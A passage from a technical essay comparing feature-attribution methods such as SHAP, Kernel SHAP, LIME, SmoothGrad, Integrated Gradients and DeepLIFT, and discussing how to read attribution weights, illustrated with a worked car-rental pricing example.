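Every row adds up to 8, but the days matter most in the first two rows and the extra in the last two.

Sundararajan and Najmi base their main objection to SHAP on this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019). They argue that different ways of setting up the calculation give such different results that the uniqueness theorem becomes "meaningless" (softened to "inapplicable" in the abstract of the conference version). Lundberg and Lee can reply that they claim uniqueness only "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, for a given meaning of "absent". The theorem (with symmetry added) still holds, but it cannot show that one row of the table is better than another. Calling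 a contribution "the SHAP value" without naming the background values therefore leaves out a choice that the theorem does not settle.

Inconsistent terminology makes it harder to tell which choice a paper has made. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) follows common usage in calling the marginal average "interventional" and the conditional average "observational". In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), "interventional" instead means drawing the absent values according to the real-world causal links between features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) calls that approach "causal" because "interventional" already meant the marginal average.

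### Marginal or conditional?

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional average, then approximate it with the marginal average, which is exact if the features are independent. For linear models, they suggest simplifying further by setting absent features to their average values. Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic method in the same paper, uses the marginal average in practice. So when features are related, the best-known method calculates something different from its own definition.

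Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal average, which SHAP treats as an approximation, is correct, and that SHAP is wrong to define its values by the conditional average. Their reasoning relies on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Learning that a past customer took an extra also tells us something about how long she probably rented the car, but typing an extra into the program does not change the number of rental days. They argue that an explanation of the program should show what happens when we set its inputs, as the marginal average does. They therefore regard it as a mistake to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

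The conditional average can also give credit to features that a model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model with two features that returns the square of the second and ignores the first. In almost all the data, the first feature is 1 and the second is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. For that case, the model's output is 25, about 22.5 above the average. The conditional Shapley values give each feature half of this difference, because knowing that the first feature is 5 is enough to know that the second is also 5.

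They found the same problem in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model for predicting the progression of the disease used only three of the ten features, but the conditional average gave the other seven non-zero contributions too. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made the problem worse. No two patients then shared an exact value, so any single feature could identify a patient, and whichever feature came first in an order received all the credit. Averaging over all orders therefore gave every feature the same contribution. Treating patients with similar values as matches avoids this, but the contributions then depend on how similar the values have to be. With a fixed baseline, the seven unused features received zero.

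Some people want to give credit to features the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A model could discriminate this way without taking race as an input, and the marginal average would give race a contribution of exactly zero. The conditional average can reveal the connection, which an auditor may be looking for.

But its results depend on which features the auditor chooses to include. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose the branch also records the number of items on each customer's list of extras, which always equals the number of extras. The program never reads this number. With the conditional average, the contributions were 1 for the days and 3 for the extras. Including the copy changes them to 0.67 for the days and 1.67 each for the extras and the copy. The contribution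 of the days falls by a third, although neither the program nor the past rentals have changed.

Like standard tabular LIME, the marginal average queries f on inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third almost always breaks this relation, so the contributions depend partly on f's arbitrary behaviour on impossible inputs. A dishonest developer can exploit this. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

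Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two averages a catch-22. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument if the goal is only to explain what f does with its inputs, since that explanation should not give credit to a feature that f ignores. The conditional average is suitable for describing the model and the data together. The marginal average still has the problem of odd inputs. A fixed baseline has it too, as the rental of zero days shows.

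Whichever approach they choose, users can state what they are comparing the prediction with. Kumar and colleagues discuss Merrick and Taly's proposal to treat Shapley values as explaining why the output is f(x) rather than f(r), where r is a reference input that the user selects. An average prediction is a less natural point of comparison because it may not match the prediction for any real case. For the rental customer, a typical booking is probably a more useful reference than an empty one, and the firm should tell her which booking it used.

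### Linear models

For a linear model, the order in which features are added makes no difference under a fixed baseline or the marginal average, and the Shapley value reduces to a simple formula. Let

f(x) = b + c1·x1 + c2·x2 + … + cF·xF

and let mi be the average of feature i in the background data. With the marginal average, v(S) contains ci·xi if feature i is in S and ci·mi if it is not. Adding feature i to any set therefore changes v by

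ci·xi − ci·mi = ci·(xi − mi)

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. This amount is the same whatever features are already present, so averaging it over all orders doesn't change it.

Another firm charges a fixed fee of 1, plus 2 per day and 4 per extra, so a booking of 4 days and 1 extra costs 13. If the background is the same four rentals as before, with averages of 3 days and 0.25 extras, the days contribute 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 and the extra contributes 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3. If a customer booked exactly 3 days, the days would contribute zero, although each day still costs 2.

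The constant is the output with every feature absent:

φ0 = b + c1·m1 + c2·m2 + … + cF·mF

The constant is the average prediction, which is 8 for this firm, and 8 + 2 + 3 = 13. Lundberg and Lee give the correct contributions in their corollary on linear models but print the constant as b. With b = 1 the total would be 6, which violates local accuracy. This also contradicts the definition of local accuracy in the published version of the paper, where the constant is the output with all features missing. Anyone who programs the method from the corollary should use the average prediction as the constant.

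With the conditional average, the simple formula holds if the features are independent, but it can fail if they are related. In the four rentals, the only customer with an extra also rented for 4 days, so knowing that a customer had an extra reveals the number of days. The conditional contributions for the second firm are 1.5 for the days and 3.5 for the extra, even though its prices are linear.

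### Kernel SHAP: Shapley values from a regression

The Shapley formula uses v for every set of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of sets. There are 4 sets for two features and about a million for twenty. With the marginal average, the model must also be queried once per background input for each set. Lundberg and Lee therefore looked for a way to estimate all the contributions together from fewer sets.

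They noticed that LIME already fits an additive formula to altered inputs by weighted least squares, and they asked which kernel would make its weights equal to the Shapley values. With no penalty for complexity, the answer is

π(z′) = (F − 1) / [ C(F, s) · s · (F − s) ]

where s is the number of features present in z′ and C(F, s) is the number of different sets of that size. This is the Shapley kernel, and the method that uses it is Kernel SHAP.

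With four features, a set of one or three features has a kernel weight of 1/4 and a set of two has 1/8. Nearly empty inputs therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME's kernel for text gives the nearly empty ones almost no weight. The Shapley kernel does not favor inputs close to x, because the Shapley value gives equal weight to what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last.

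For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero, so the kernel weight is infinite. Any error on these two inputs would make the total loss infinite, so g must match the model's output on both exactly. Matching on the empty set fixes the constant at the output with every feature absent, and matching on the full set is local accuracy. Software can avoid the infinite weights by using these two conditions to eliminate two of the unknowns and then fitting the rest.

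The rental with a baseline of zeros shows how this works. The constant must be 0 and the two contributions must add up to 8, so if the days contribute t, the extra contributes 8 − t. The two remaining sets have equal kernel weights, and their prices are 4 for the days alone and 0 for the extra alone. The regression therefore minimizes

(4 − t)² + (0 − (8 − t))²

The smallest value occurs at t = 6, which gives 6 to the days and 2 to the extra, the same split as averaging over the orders. Taken separately, the two features account for 4 of the 8, and least squares divides the remaining 4 equally because this keeps the larger error as small as possible. The formula is still wrong by 2 on each of these partly filled bookings.

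With two or three features, all the finite kernel weights are equal, so an unweighted regression with the same two conditions would give the same answer. From four features onwards, the shape of the kernel matters. van Batenburg gives a full proof for any number of features, having found the original one incomplete. He uses the two exact conditions to eliminate the constant and one contribution, then sets the derivative of the weighted squared error to zero. The error is a convex function of the remaining contributions, so the solution is a minimum. In the solution for feature i, each v(S) has a coefficient that depends only on the size of S and on whether S contains i. For a set of s features that contains i, the coefficient is

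1 / [ s · C(F, s) ]

and removing i from that set gives a set with the same coefficient but a minus sign. Each pair therefore contributes the amount that feature i adds, multiplied by exactly the weight in the Shapley formula. A kernel with a different shape would produce different coefficients, and the results would in general no longer be Shapley values, even if they still added up to f(x).

Lundberg and Lee acknowledge a similar earlier result in econometrics, where Charnes and colleagues derived Shapley values from a minimization problem in 1988. Its use for explaining models was new. Kernel SHAP needs fewer queries for similar accuracy than the sampling methods of Štrumbelj and Kononenko and of Datta and colleagues, because those methods estimate each contribution separately, while every query in the regression helps to estimate all of them. The result is exact only if the regression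 includes every set of features, and with more than about twenty features Kernel SHAP has to use a sample of the sets.

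## How the methods fit one linear form, and where they part

Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with a different kernel. Several researchers have proposed frameworks that extend this comparison to methods that fit no regression, such as those based on a model's gradients. Each framework keeps one thing constant across the methods and lets the rest vary, so a method can belong to one framework and not to another. Even among methods that share the linear formula, some explain a linear model by returning its coefficients, while others return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value.

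### What each framework holds fixed

Lundberg and Lee place a method in their additive class if we can write its output as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present, regardless of how the method finds those numbers.

DeepLIFT shows that this condition is easy to meet. It compares a neural network's activity on x with its activity on a reference input r, and passes the differences back from the output to the features, layer by layer. The contributions add up to f(x) − f(r). Adding f(r) as the constant gives an additive formula that is exact when all features are present and when all are absent, but can be far from f when only some are present.

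*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) instead groups methods by a shared operation, the removal of features. As *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) summarizes the finding, many methods estimate a feature's importance from how the model's behaviour changes after the feature is removed. These include Kernel SHAP, LIME for text, and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the drop in the output. A method that only moves the number of days up or down a little is not in this group because it removes nothing.

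In their own framework, Han and colleagues fix the purpose, which they call local function approximation. A method belongs if it chooses g to minimize

average of ℓ(f, g, z) over altered inputs z from a neighbourhood of x

where the loss ℓ measures how far g is from f. The average loss may be zero only if g and f agree on the whole neighbourhood. Han and colleagues showed that eight methods fit this description with a linear g and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. (They also proved that no single formula can do well on every neighbourhood unless f is itself simple enough.)

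| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus normally distributed noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normally distributed noise | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla gradients | x plus noise that shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | x multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | x multiplied by a random number that approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
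| LIME | x with some features set to zero, mostly copies close to x | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | x with some features set to zero, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x with one feature at a time set to zero | Squared error |

The entry for LIME describes the basic method, without the binning that its software applies to tabular data. Occlusion fits the scheme less naturally than the other methods because its squared error compares g with the drop in f's output when features are removed, rather than with the output itself.

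### Why gradient methods belong

Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input all start from the slopes of f. Vanilla gradients are simply the slopes at x. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over many noisy copies of x, because the slopes of a neural network can change sharply over tiny distances. Neither method fits a line to the model's outputs. Han and colleagues include them by using a loss that compares slopes:

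ℓ = ‖∇f(z) − ∇g(z)‖²

Here ∇ is the gradient, and the loss is the sum over features of the squared differences between the slopes of f and g. Since g is linear, its slopes are its weights, which are the same everywhere. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the weights with the smallest average squared distance to the slopes of f in the neighbourhood. These weights are the average of those slopes, which is what SmoothGrad calculates.

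Matching slopes does not determine the constant, because a formula that is too high by 5 everywhere still has the right slopes. Han and colleagues suggest setting the constant to f(0), the output when every feature is zero. This works if f is linear, but not for the rental program. It charges 0 for an empty booking, so g would give 0 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 12 for a booking that costs 8. The constant has to be −4, as in the earlier formula, for g to match the price.

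Integrated Gradients also averages slopes, but along the straight line from a baseline to x, and then multiplies each average by the change in that feature. With a baseline of zeros, the customer's booking grows from nothing to 4 days and 1 extra, with 2 days and half an extra at the midpoint. The price per day rises from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5, so the method attributes 4 × 1.5 = 6 to the days. The price per extra rises from 0 to 4 and averages 2, so it attributes 1 × 2 = 2 to the extra.

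These numbers match the Shapley values, but the two methods do not always agree. If the price were the number of days squared, multiplied by the number of extras, the booking would cost 16. The Shapley values would split this equally, while Integrated Gradients would give the days two thirds. Gradient × Input uses only the slopes at the full booking, so for the original price it gives the days 4 × 2 = 8 and the extra 1 × 4 = 4.

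### Continuous LIME and SmoothGrad

In the table, SmoothGrad and C-LIME use the same noisy copies of x, but SmoothGrad averages the model's slopes at those copies, while C-LIME fits a line to the model's outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that both methods approach the same weights as the number of copies grows.

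C-LIME, short for Continuous LIME, is a simplified version of LIME for numerical features. It has no bins, no penalty for complexity and no kernel. Because the noise is normally distributed around x, most copies are already near x, and every copy counts equally in the fit. When the noise for each feature is independent with variance σ², the weight on feature i is

wi = cov(zi, f(z)) / σ²

This is the usual least-squares slope, the covariance between the feature and the output divided by the feature's variance. By Stein's lemma, the covariance between a normal variable and a function of it equals the variance times the function's average slope. Dividing by the variance leaves the average slope, which is SmoothGrad's weight.

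For the rental, both methods give 2 per day and 4 per extra. These are also the exact slopes at the booking, but the theorem does not guarantee that match. If the price were the cube of the number of days, the slope at 4 days would be 48, but both methods would give 51 when the noise has a standard deviation of one day. The two methods give the same result for any width of neighbourhood, but that result approaches the slope at x only as the noise shrinks.

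Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for every function f, but Stein's lemma requires a function without jumps. Suppose the rental program rounds part-days up to whole days. The price is then flat between whole days, so its slope with respect to days is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined, and SmoothGrad gives days a weight of zero. C-LIME still gives a weight of about 2 per day if the noise is about a day wide, because it fits a line through the steps. Decision trees and random forests consist entirely of such steps, so the two methods do not agree on them.

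SmoothGrad and C-LIME also need different numbers of samples. In Agarwal and colleagues' guarantees, the number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number C-LIME needs grows slightly faster than the number of features. This makes sense because one gradient contains a slope for every feature, while one query returns a single output. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the guarantees require, and SmoothGrad still converged faster. C-LIME has the advantage of not needing access to the gradient.

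### Why DeepLIFT is in one class and not the other

A method that approximates f can depend only on f's outputs and slopes, so it must give the same explanation for two networks that return the same output for every input. Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT because it lacks this property, called implementation invariance.

DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule replaces the slope of each non-linear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. DeepLIFT then chains these ratios backwards through the network. Because the ratios depend on the network's internal steps, they can differ between two networks that calculate the same function.

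We can see this with the rental price and a reference of 1 day and no extras, which costs 1. Let m be the number of extras plus 1, so that the price is days × m. One network could calculate it from two squares, as

[(days + m)² − (days − m)²] / 4

and another could add the logarithms of days and m and take the exponential of the sum. Both return 8 for the customer's booking, which is 7 more than the reference. DeepLIFT divides the 7 as follows:

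| How the network multiplies | Days | Extras |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Logarithms | 4.67 | 2.33 |

Both rows add up to 7, so both explanations satisfy Lundberg and Lee's definition. But no fit to the prices could produce both, since the prices are the same.

Han and colleagues' class separates methods by their general rules, so a method outside it can still return the same weights as a method inside it on a particular network. They exclude layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Ancona and colleagues that one common version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same weights as Gradient × Input in a network with only ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and no bias terms. Ancona and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approaches Integrated Gradients for small changes in the input, provided that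 the network has a simple layered structure.

### A taxonomy by choices

In a preprint from July 2026, Sarpong and Commey return to the additive form with a 1 or 0 for each feature. They describe it as the common language of LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients, which differ only in how they calculate the weights. They sort the methods into four families, based on Shapley values, paths, gradients and backpropagation, or perturbation. Five choices then specify a method, though most methods involve only some of them:

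- the value function, meaning what the model returns when some features are absent
- the reference that the prediction is compared with
- the path from the reference to x, for methods that average slopes along one
- the distribution of altered inputs
- the conservation rule, meaning the total that a backpropagation method preserves from layer to layer

The methods also differ in which formal requirements they satisfy. Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT always satisfy local accuracy. LIME satisfies it under some conditions, and Gradient × Input does so only if the model f is linear. SmoothGrad and occlusion do not satisfy it in general. Only methods based on Shapley values satisfy consistency, and some of those do so only conditionally.

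The taxonomy is more useful than Lundberg and Lee's definition for comparing two explanations, because it records the choices that made them different. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if both methods used the same value function, baseline, path and altered inputs. Their tables are less reliable on details. One lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation-invariant, while another lists its invariance as conditional. The two rental networks show that the conditional entry is correct.

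### Coefficients or contributions

Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing a method, which they call model recovery. If f is linear, a linear explanation could match it perfectly, so a good method should return f's coefficients.

For example, the firm charges a fixed fee of 1, plus 2 per day and 4 per extra. For a customer with four days and one extra, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients return the coefficients, 2 for days and 4 for extras, so they pass the test. With absent features set to zero, the other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, which gives 8 for days and 4 for extras. The two groups therefore rank the features in opposite orders, even though the model is linear and no method makes an approximation error.

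Han and colleagues describe the second result as coefficient × input because their versions of these methods use a background of zero. For features that are 1 or 0, such as whether a word appears in a text, the two results are the same for every word present.

Han and colleagues checked the split on World Health Organization life-expectancy data, with 2,938 country records and 20 numerical features. They trained a linear regression, explained its predictions for 100 randomly chosen test cases, and measured how far each explanation was from the regression's coefficients and from the coefficients multiplied by the inputs. SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients matched the coefficients, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input matched the products. The results were similar for a logistic regression on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit. Han and colleagues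 did not report C-LIME in this experiment.

The algebra already predicts this result for a linear model, so the experiment mainly confirms that Captum, a widely used software library from Meta, behaves as expected. The same two groups appeared when Han and colleagues explained small neural networks trained on the life-expectancy data. But those networks may have been close to linear themselves, since their test error was only slightly lower than the linear regression's (about 0.000082 versus 0.000098). On a strongly non-linear model, the five methods that return products can differ much more from one another, as they do in the rental price example.

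### Does an on/off fit approximate the model?

Han and colleagues object to fits on zeros and ones for a more basic reason. The black box f takes days and extras as inputs, while LIME's g takes a 1 or a 0 for each, and two functions with different inputs cannot approximate each other. They write that fitting such a g to a model with continuous inputs "is not true function approximation". This is hard to reconcile with their own table, which includes LIME and Kernel SHAP. Those methods belong in the table only because the loss evaluates g on the zeros and ones and f on the altered booking.

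Their remedy is to give g the altered booking as well. For the linear firm, g would then multiply its weight on days by 4 instead of 1, so that weight would fall from 8 to 2, the true coefficient. The same change would turn Gradient × Input into vanilla gradients.

Even with this change, an on/off fit can miss what a model does between the two settings, as Han and colleagues show with sine waves. If a model returned the sine of π times the number of days, its output would be 0 at both zero and four days. An on/off fit would find no effect of days, although the output rises and falls several times in between. Han and colleagues therefore recommend C-LIME, SmoothGrad or vanilla gradients for continuous features and the on/off methods for binary ones. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for features that take several separate values, which strictly speaking include the number of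 extras.

The objection is sound for a linear proxy model, which is meant to predict f on nearby inputs, but weaker for an additive attribution, which has a different purpose. In *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, Amparore and colleagues describe a feature as important in LIME if changing it around x changes the output a lot, and in SHAP if moving it from its background value to its value in x does so. The customer who asks what she has paid for wants the kind of answer SHAP gives.

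An additive attribution can also recover a linear model in terms of its own on/off variables. For the linear firm, the formula 1 + 8 × (days present) + 4 × (extras present) gives 1, 5, 9 and 13 for the four on/off combinations, which are exactly the firm's prices. The formula fails Han and colleagues' test because it describes only the choice between this booking and an empty one, so it gives no price for a booking of 5 days.

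### One booking, five sets of weights

The original rental program, which multiplies the days by the extras plus 1, shows how much the altered inputs matter when f is not linear. The table sets absent features to zero, and g(x) is the price the formula gives for the customer's own booking, for which the true price is 8.

| Altered bookings | Extras | Days | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed noise around the booking | 4 | 2 | 8 |
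| All on/off combinations, counted equally | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| All on/off combinations, Shapley kernel | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| All on/off combinations, each absence halving the count | 2.67 | 6.67 | 7.56 |
| Single removals | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The noisy bookings produce slopes, as with C-LIME. All the other rows produce contributions, and they put the days first.

Counting every combination equally gives the same weights as the Shapley kernel only because there are two features. The equal count averages what a feature adds across all sets of the other features, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value, while the Shapley value averages it across all orders in which the features can be added. If a charge of 12 applies only when three particular features are all present, the Shapley value gives each of them 4 and the equal count gives each of them 3. Even with two features, the constant is 0 with the Shapley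 kernel but −1 with the equal count, so the equal count gives 7 for a booking that costs 8.

In the fourth row, a booking with one feature absent counts half as much as the full booking, and an empty booking counts a quarter as much. This resembles LIME's kernel, which counts copies close to x more heavily. If each absence reduced the count further, the weights would move towards 4 and 8, as in single removals, and the constant would move towards −4. With those values, the formula gives the correct price for every booking except the empty one.

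The total of 12 in the last row is therefore the sum of the single removals and a constant of 0, the price of an empty booking.

All the regressions in the table include a constant. Han and colleagues omit it from their general formula for g, which makes no difference for noise centred on x but changes the weights for on/off inputs. Without a constant, the equal count would give 1.33 for the extras and 5.33 for the days. Software that follows their table literally could therefore return different weights from LIME.

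### Converting contributions into slopes

For a linear model, dividing a contribution by the difference between the feature's value and its background value gives back the coefficient:

slope = contribution / (value − background value)

Lundberg and Lee use the same ratio in Deep SHAP, their version of DeepLIFT, where it takes the place of a slope as the calculation moves backwards through the network. Amparore and colleagues use it to turn SHAP's output into a formula that takes ordinary feature values. They set

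w0 = φ0 and wi = φi / (xi − μi)

where μi is the average background value of feature i, and they state that the resulting g equals f at x. In general it does not. For the linear firm, with a background of 3 days and 0.25 extras on average, the constant φ0 was 8 and the contributions were 2 for the days and 3 for the extra. The conversion gives 2 / 1 = 2 per day and 3 / 0.75 = 4 per extra, which are the right slopes. But the formula then gives 8 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 20 for a booking that costs 13.

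The constant is wrong because φ0 is the average price, which already includes the cost of 3 days and 0.25 extras. We can correct it by subtracting that cost:

w0 = φ0 − (w1·μ1 + … + wF·μF)

For the firm, the constant is 8 − 6 − 1 = 1, its fixed fee, and the formula gives 13. We can also keep φ0 as the constant if we measure each feature from its background average, so that 4 days becomes 1 and 1 extra becomes 0.75. The mistake is the reverse of the one in Lundberg and Lee's corollary on linear models.

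When f is not linear, the ratio is no longer the slope at x. The next table converts the contributions calculated earlier for the original program under four meanings of "absent".

| Meaning of "absent" | Price per day | Price per extra |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 days, 0 extras | 1.5 | 2 |
| Baseline of 2 days, 1 extra | 2 | undefined |
| Marginal average over four rentals | 1.5 | 3.33 |
| Conditional average over four rentals | 1 | 4 |
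| Actual slopes at the booking | 2 | 4 |

With a baseline of zeros, the converted values of 1.5 and 2 are the average slopes that Integrated Gradients computes along the path from an empty booking to the real one. They would mislead a customer who wants to know the price of a second extra, which is 4.

A contribution can't be converted to a slope if the feature's value equals its background value. The customer and the typical rental both have 1 extra, so the contribution and the difference are both 0, and their ratio is undefined. To find the slope, she would have to query the program again with a different number of extras.

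Values close to the background average can cause even more trouble, because the conversion gives a slope that may be meaningless. Suppose a customer has 1 extra and rents for 3.01 days, when the four past rentals average 3 days. With the marginal average, the contribution of the days is about −0.11. Dividing by 0.01, the difference from the average, gives a slope of about −10.9 per day, although another day would add 2 to her price.

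## Reading the size of a weight as importance

Slopes and contributions both end up as bars on a chart, and most people assume that the longest bar belongs to the most important feature. They are comparing the absolute values of the weights, which makes sense only if four premises hold:

1. The weights are in comparable units.
2. "Important" has a single meaning, and the weights measure it.
3. Each feature can change while the others stay the same.
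4. The features interact little, so each weight means much the same whatever the other features are.

The rental program, which charges days × (extras + 1), violates the fourth premise. Its slope per day is the number of extras plus 1, and its slope per extra is the number of days. For a booking of 4 days and 1 extra, the slope is 2 per day and 4 per extra, so extras rank first. For a booking of 1 day and 3 extras, the slope is 4 per day and 1 per extra, so days rank first.

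### Units and reference values

Suppose the firm records rental length in weeks. The slope for length is now 14 per week instead of 2 per day, while the slope for the extras is still 4. Rental length has moved from second to first, although the program and the booking are the same.

The usual remedy is to standardize each slope by multiplying it by the feature's standard deviation. In the small branch's four past rentals, the standard deviation is 1 for the days and about 0.43 for the extras, so the standardized slopes are 2 and 1.73. Switching to weeks no longer changes them. But the ranking now depends on the other customers. At a branch where half the customers take two extras and half take none, the extras have a standard deviation of 1 and a standardized slope of 4, so they would rank first for the same booking.

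Contributions avoid the problem of units because they are all amounts of money, whether the firm counts days or weeks, but they depend on the background values. If the typical rental also has one extra, the customer's extra contributes 0, although its slope is 4. A feature can therefore have a contribution of zero even when changing it would change the price.

### What "important" can mean

Statisticians had the same difficulty with regression coefficients long before LIME and SHAP. In *Interpreting and Using Regression* (1982), the political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished three kinds of importance. Theoretical importance is the coefficient, which is how much the outcome changes per unit of the feature. Level importance is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's average, which is the feature's contribution to the average outcome. Dispersion importance is the standardized coefficient,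 which shows how much the feature's usual variation changes the outcome.

Importance has two other common meanings in machine learning. It can mean a feature's contribution to a single prediction, or its usefulness for prediction, which is how much accuracy falls without the feature.

The table shows how much these meanings can differ for the firm with linear prices (a fee of 1, plus 2 per day and 4 per extra). It uses the same four past rentals and the booking of 4 days and 1 extra.

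| Meaning | Calculation | Days | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Coefficient | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution to this price | Coefficient × (value − average) | 2 | 3 |
| Level | Coefficient × average | 6 | 1 |
| Dispersion | Coefficient × standard deviation | 2 | 1.73 |
| Usefulness for prediction | Mean squared error without the feature | 2.67 | 2 |

For the last row, we predict the four prices as well as possible from the remaining feature. The extras rank first in the top two rows, and the days rank first in the other three. The model is linear and every number is exact, so none of these differences comes from approximation error.

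A customer considering a second extra needs the sensitivity. A manager who wants to know why prices vary between customers needs the dispersion, and one who wants to predict prices from fewer details needs the usefulness. A chart labelled "feature importance" could be showing any of the three.

### Absolute values and averages

Absolute values remove the sign, which can be the more informative part of a weight. With its default bins, LIME assigned weights of −11 to the days and −7 to the extras in the customer's booking. Drawn as bars of length 11 and 7, the weights still rank the days first but no longer show that both features make her rental cheaper than most. In a classifier, a bar without a sign could be the strongest evidence for or against a prediction.

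SHAP users often average the absolute contributions over many cases to get a global ranking. For the linear firm, the contributions across the four past rentals are:

| Past rental | Days | Extras |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days, no extras | −2 | −1 |
| 2 days, no extras | −2 | −1 |
| 4 days, no extras | 2 | −1 |
| 4 days, 1 extra | 2 | 3 |
| Average absolute value | 2 | 1.5 |

The days rank first overall, but for the one customer who took an extra, the extra contributed more. Rarer features can almost disappear from this ranking. If only one customer in a hundred took an extra, the average absolute contribution of the extras would fall to about 0.08, although that customer's own contribution would be 3.96. Averaging the signed contributions instead doesn't help, because in a linear model each feature's contributions add up to zero over the background data.

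### Suppressors and correlated features

Suppose the firm wants to calculate how far each customer drove. It has two odometer readings, one from when the customer collected the car and one from when she returned it, and the perfect model is linear:

distance = return reading − pick-up reading

The pick-up reading has a weight of −1, the same size as the weight on the return reading, but it may be unrelated to the outcome, since people who collect an older car don't necessarily drive further. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It improves the prediction by removing an unwanted part of another feature, in this case the distance the car had already travelled.

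Contributions can make a suppressor look even more important. Suppose the average pick-up reading is 30,000 km and the average trip is 500 km. A customer collects a car at 80,000 km and returns it at 80,300 km. With the marginal average as background, the return reading contributes +49,800 and the pick-up reading −50,000. The sum, −200, is correct because the trip was 200 km shorter than average, but both contributions are large mostly because the car is old.

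In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned neuroscientists about this effect in linear models that decode brain signals. Such a model can give a large weight to a sensor that records only noise, because subtracting that noise from another sensor's reading leaves a cleaner signal. They proposed converting the weights into a "pattern" using the covariances between features. For a model with one output, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with that output. In the odometer model, the pick-up reading's value in the pattern is zero, as long as that reading is unrelated to the distance driven.

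Rick Wilming, Haufe and colleagues extended the warning to explanation methods in 2023. They derived formulas for the output of popular methods on a simple classification problem with two features, one of them a suppressor. Most methods assigned the suppressor non-zero importance.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. The large weight correctly describes what the model uses, because adding 100 km to the pick-up reading lowers the output by 100 km. But it is misleading if we want to know which measurements are related to the outcome in the world. A medical researcher looking for signs of a disease is usually asking the second question, so a large weight would not be enough to show that a measurement is one of them.

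Correlated features cause a related problem even without suppressors. Suppose the firm's training records contain both the number of extras and the number of items on the list, and the two are always equal. The model could give extras a weight of 4 and items a weight of 0, the reverse, or 2 to each. All three models make the same predictions, but their weights rank the two features differently.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when features are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the rental example, a ranking that is faithful to each model changes from one model to the next, so it is not stable. Declaring the two features tied keeps the ranking stable but makes it incomplete. The proof requires only the "Rashomon property", which here means that equally good models disagree about which feature matters more. Such disagreement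 makes it hard to draw conclusions about the world from one model's weights, but it is less of a problem for someone who only wants to explain that model.

### Testing explanations on linear additive models

If a model is already a sum of separate terms, we can compare an explanation's weights with those terms. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, did this with two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes. The predicted probability in logistic regression is not a sum of feature terms, but its log odds are:

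log [P / (1 − P)] = w0 + w1·x1 + … + wF·xF

They took each term wi·xi as the true score of feature i for the case being explained. Naive Bayes scores a case with a similar sum, in which each term compares how likely the feature's value is in the predicted class and in the alternative.

The study tested three methods on 20 datasets. LIME and SHAP explained the log odds instead of the probability, so that their weights could be compared with the true scores. The third method, local permutation importance (LPI), replaces one feature's value with values from other cases and averages the change in the output. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues measured accuracy mainly with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. They also used Euclidean and cosine similarity, which compare the scores rather than their order.

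LIME and SHAP did well on some datasets and badly on others, and in some cases their rank correlation with the true scores was small or negative. LPI was the most accurate method by rank correlation, and LIME by the other two measures.

The same group later extended the test to 40 datasets, added linear regression, and compared absolute scores. LIME and SHAP passed the test for the linear regressions but often failed it for the classifiers. On the Audit dataset, the best average rank correlation was only 0.075 for logistic regression and 0.061 for naive Bayes. On a few others, including the Iris flower data, all three methods averaged above 0.7 for both classifiers.

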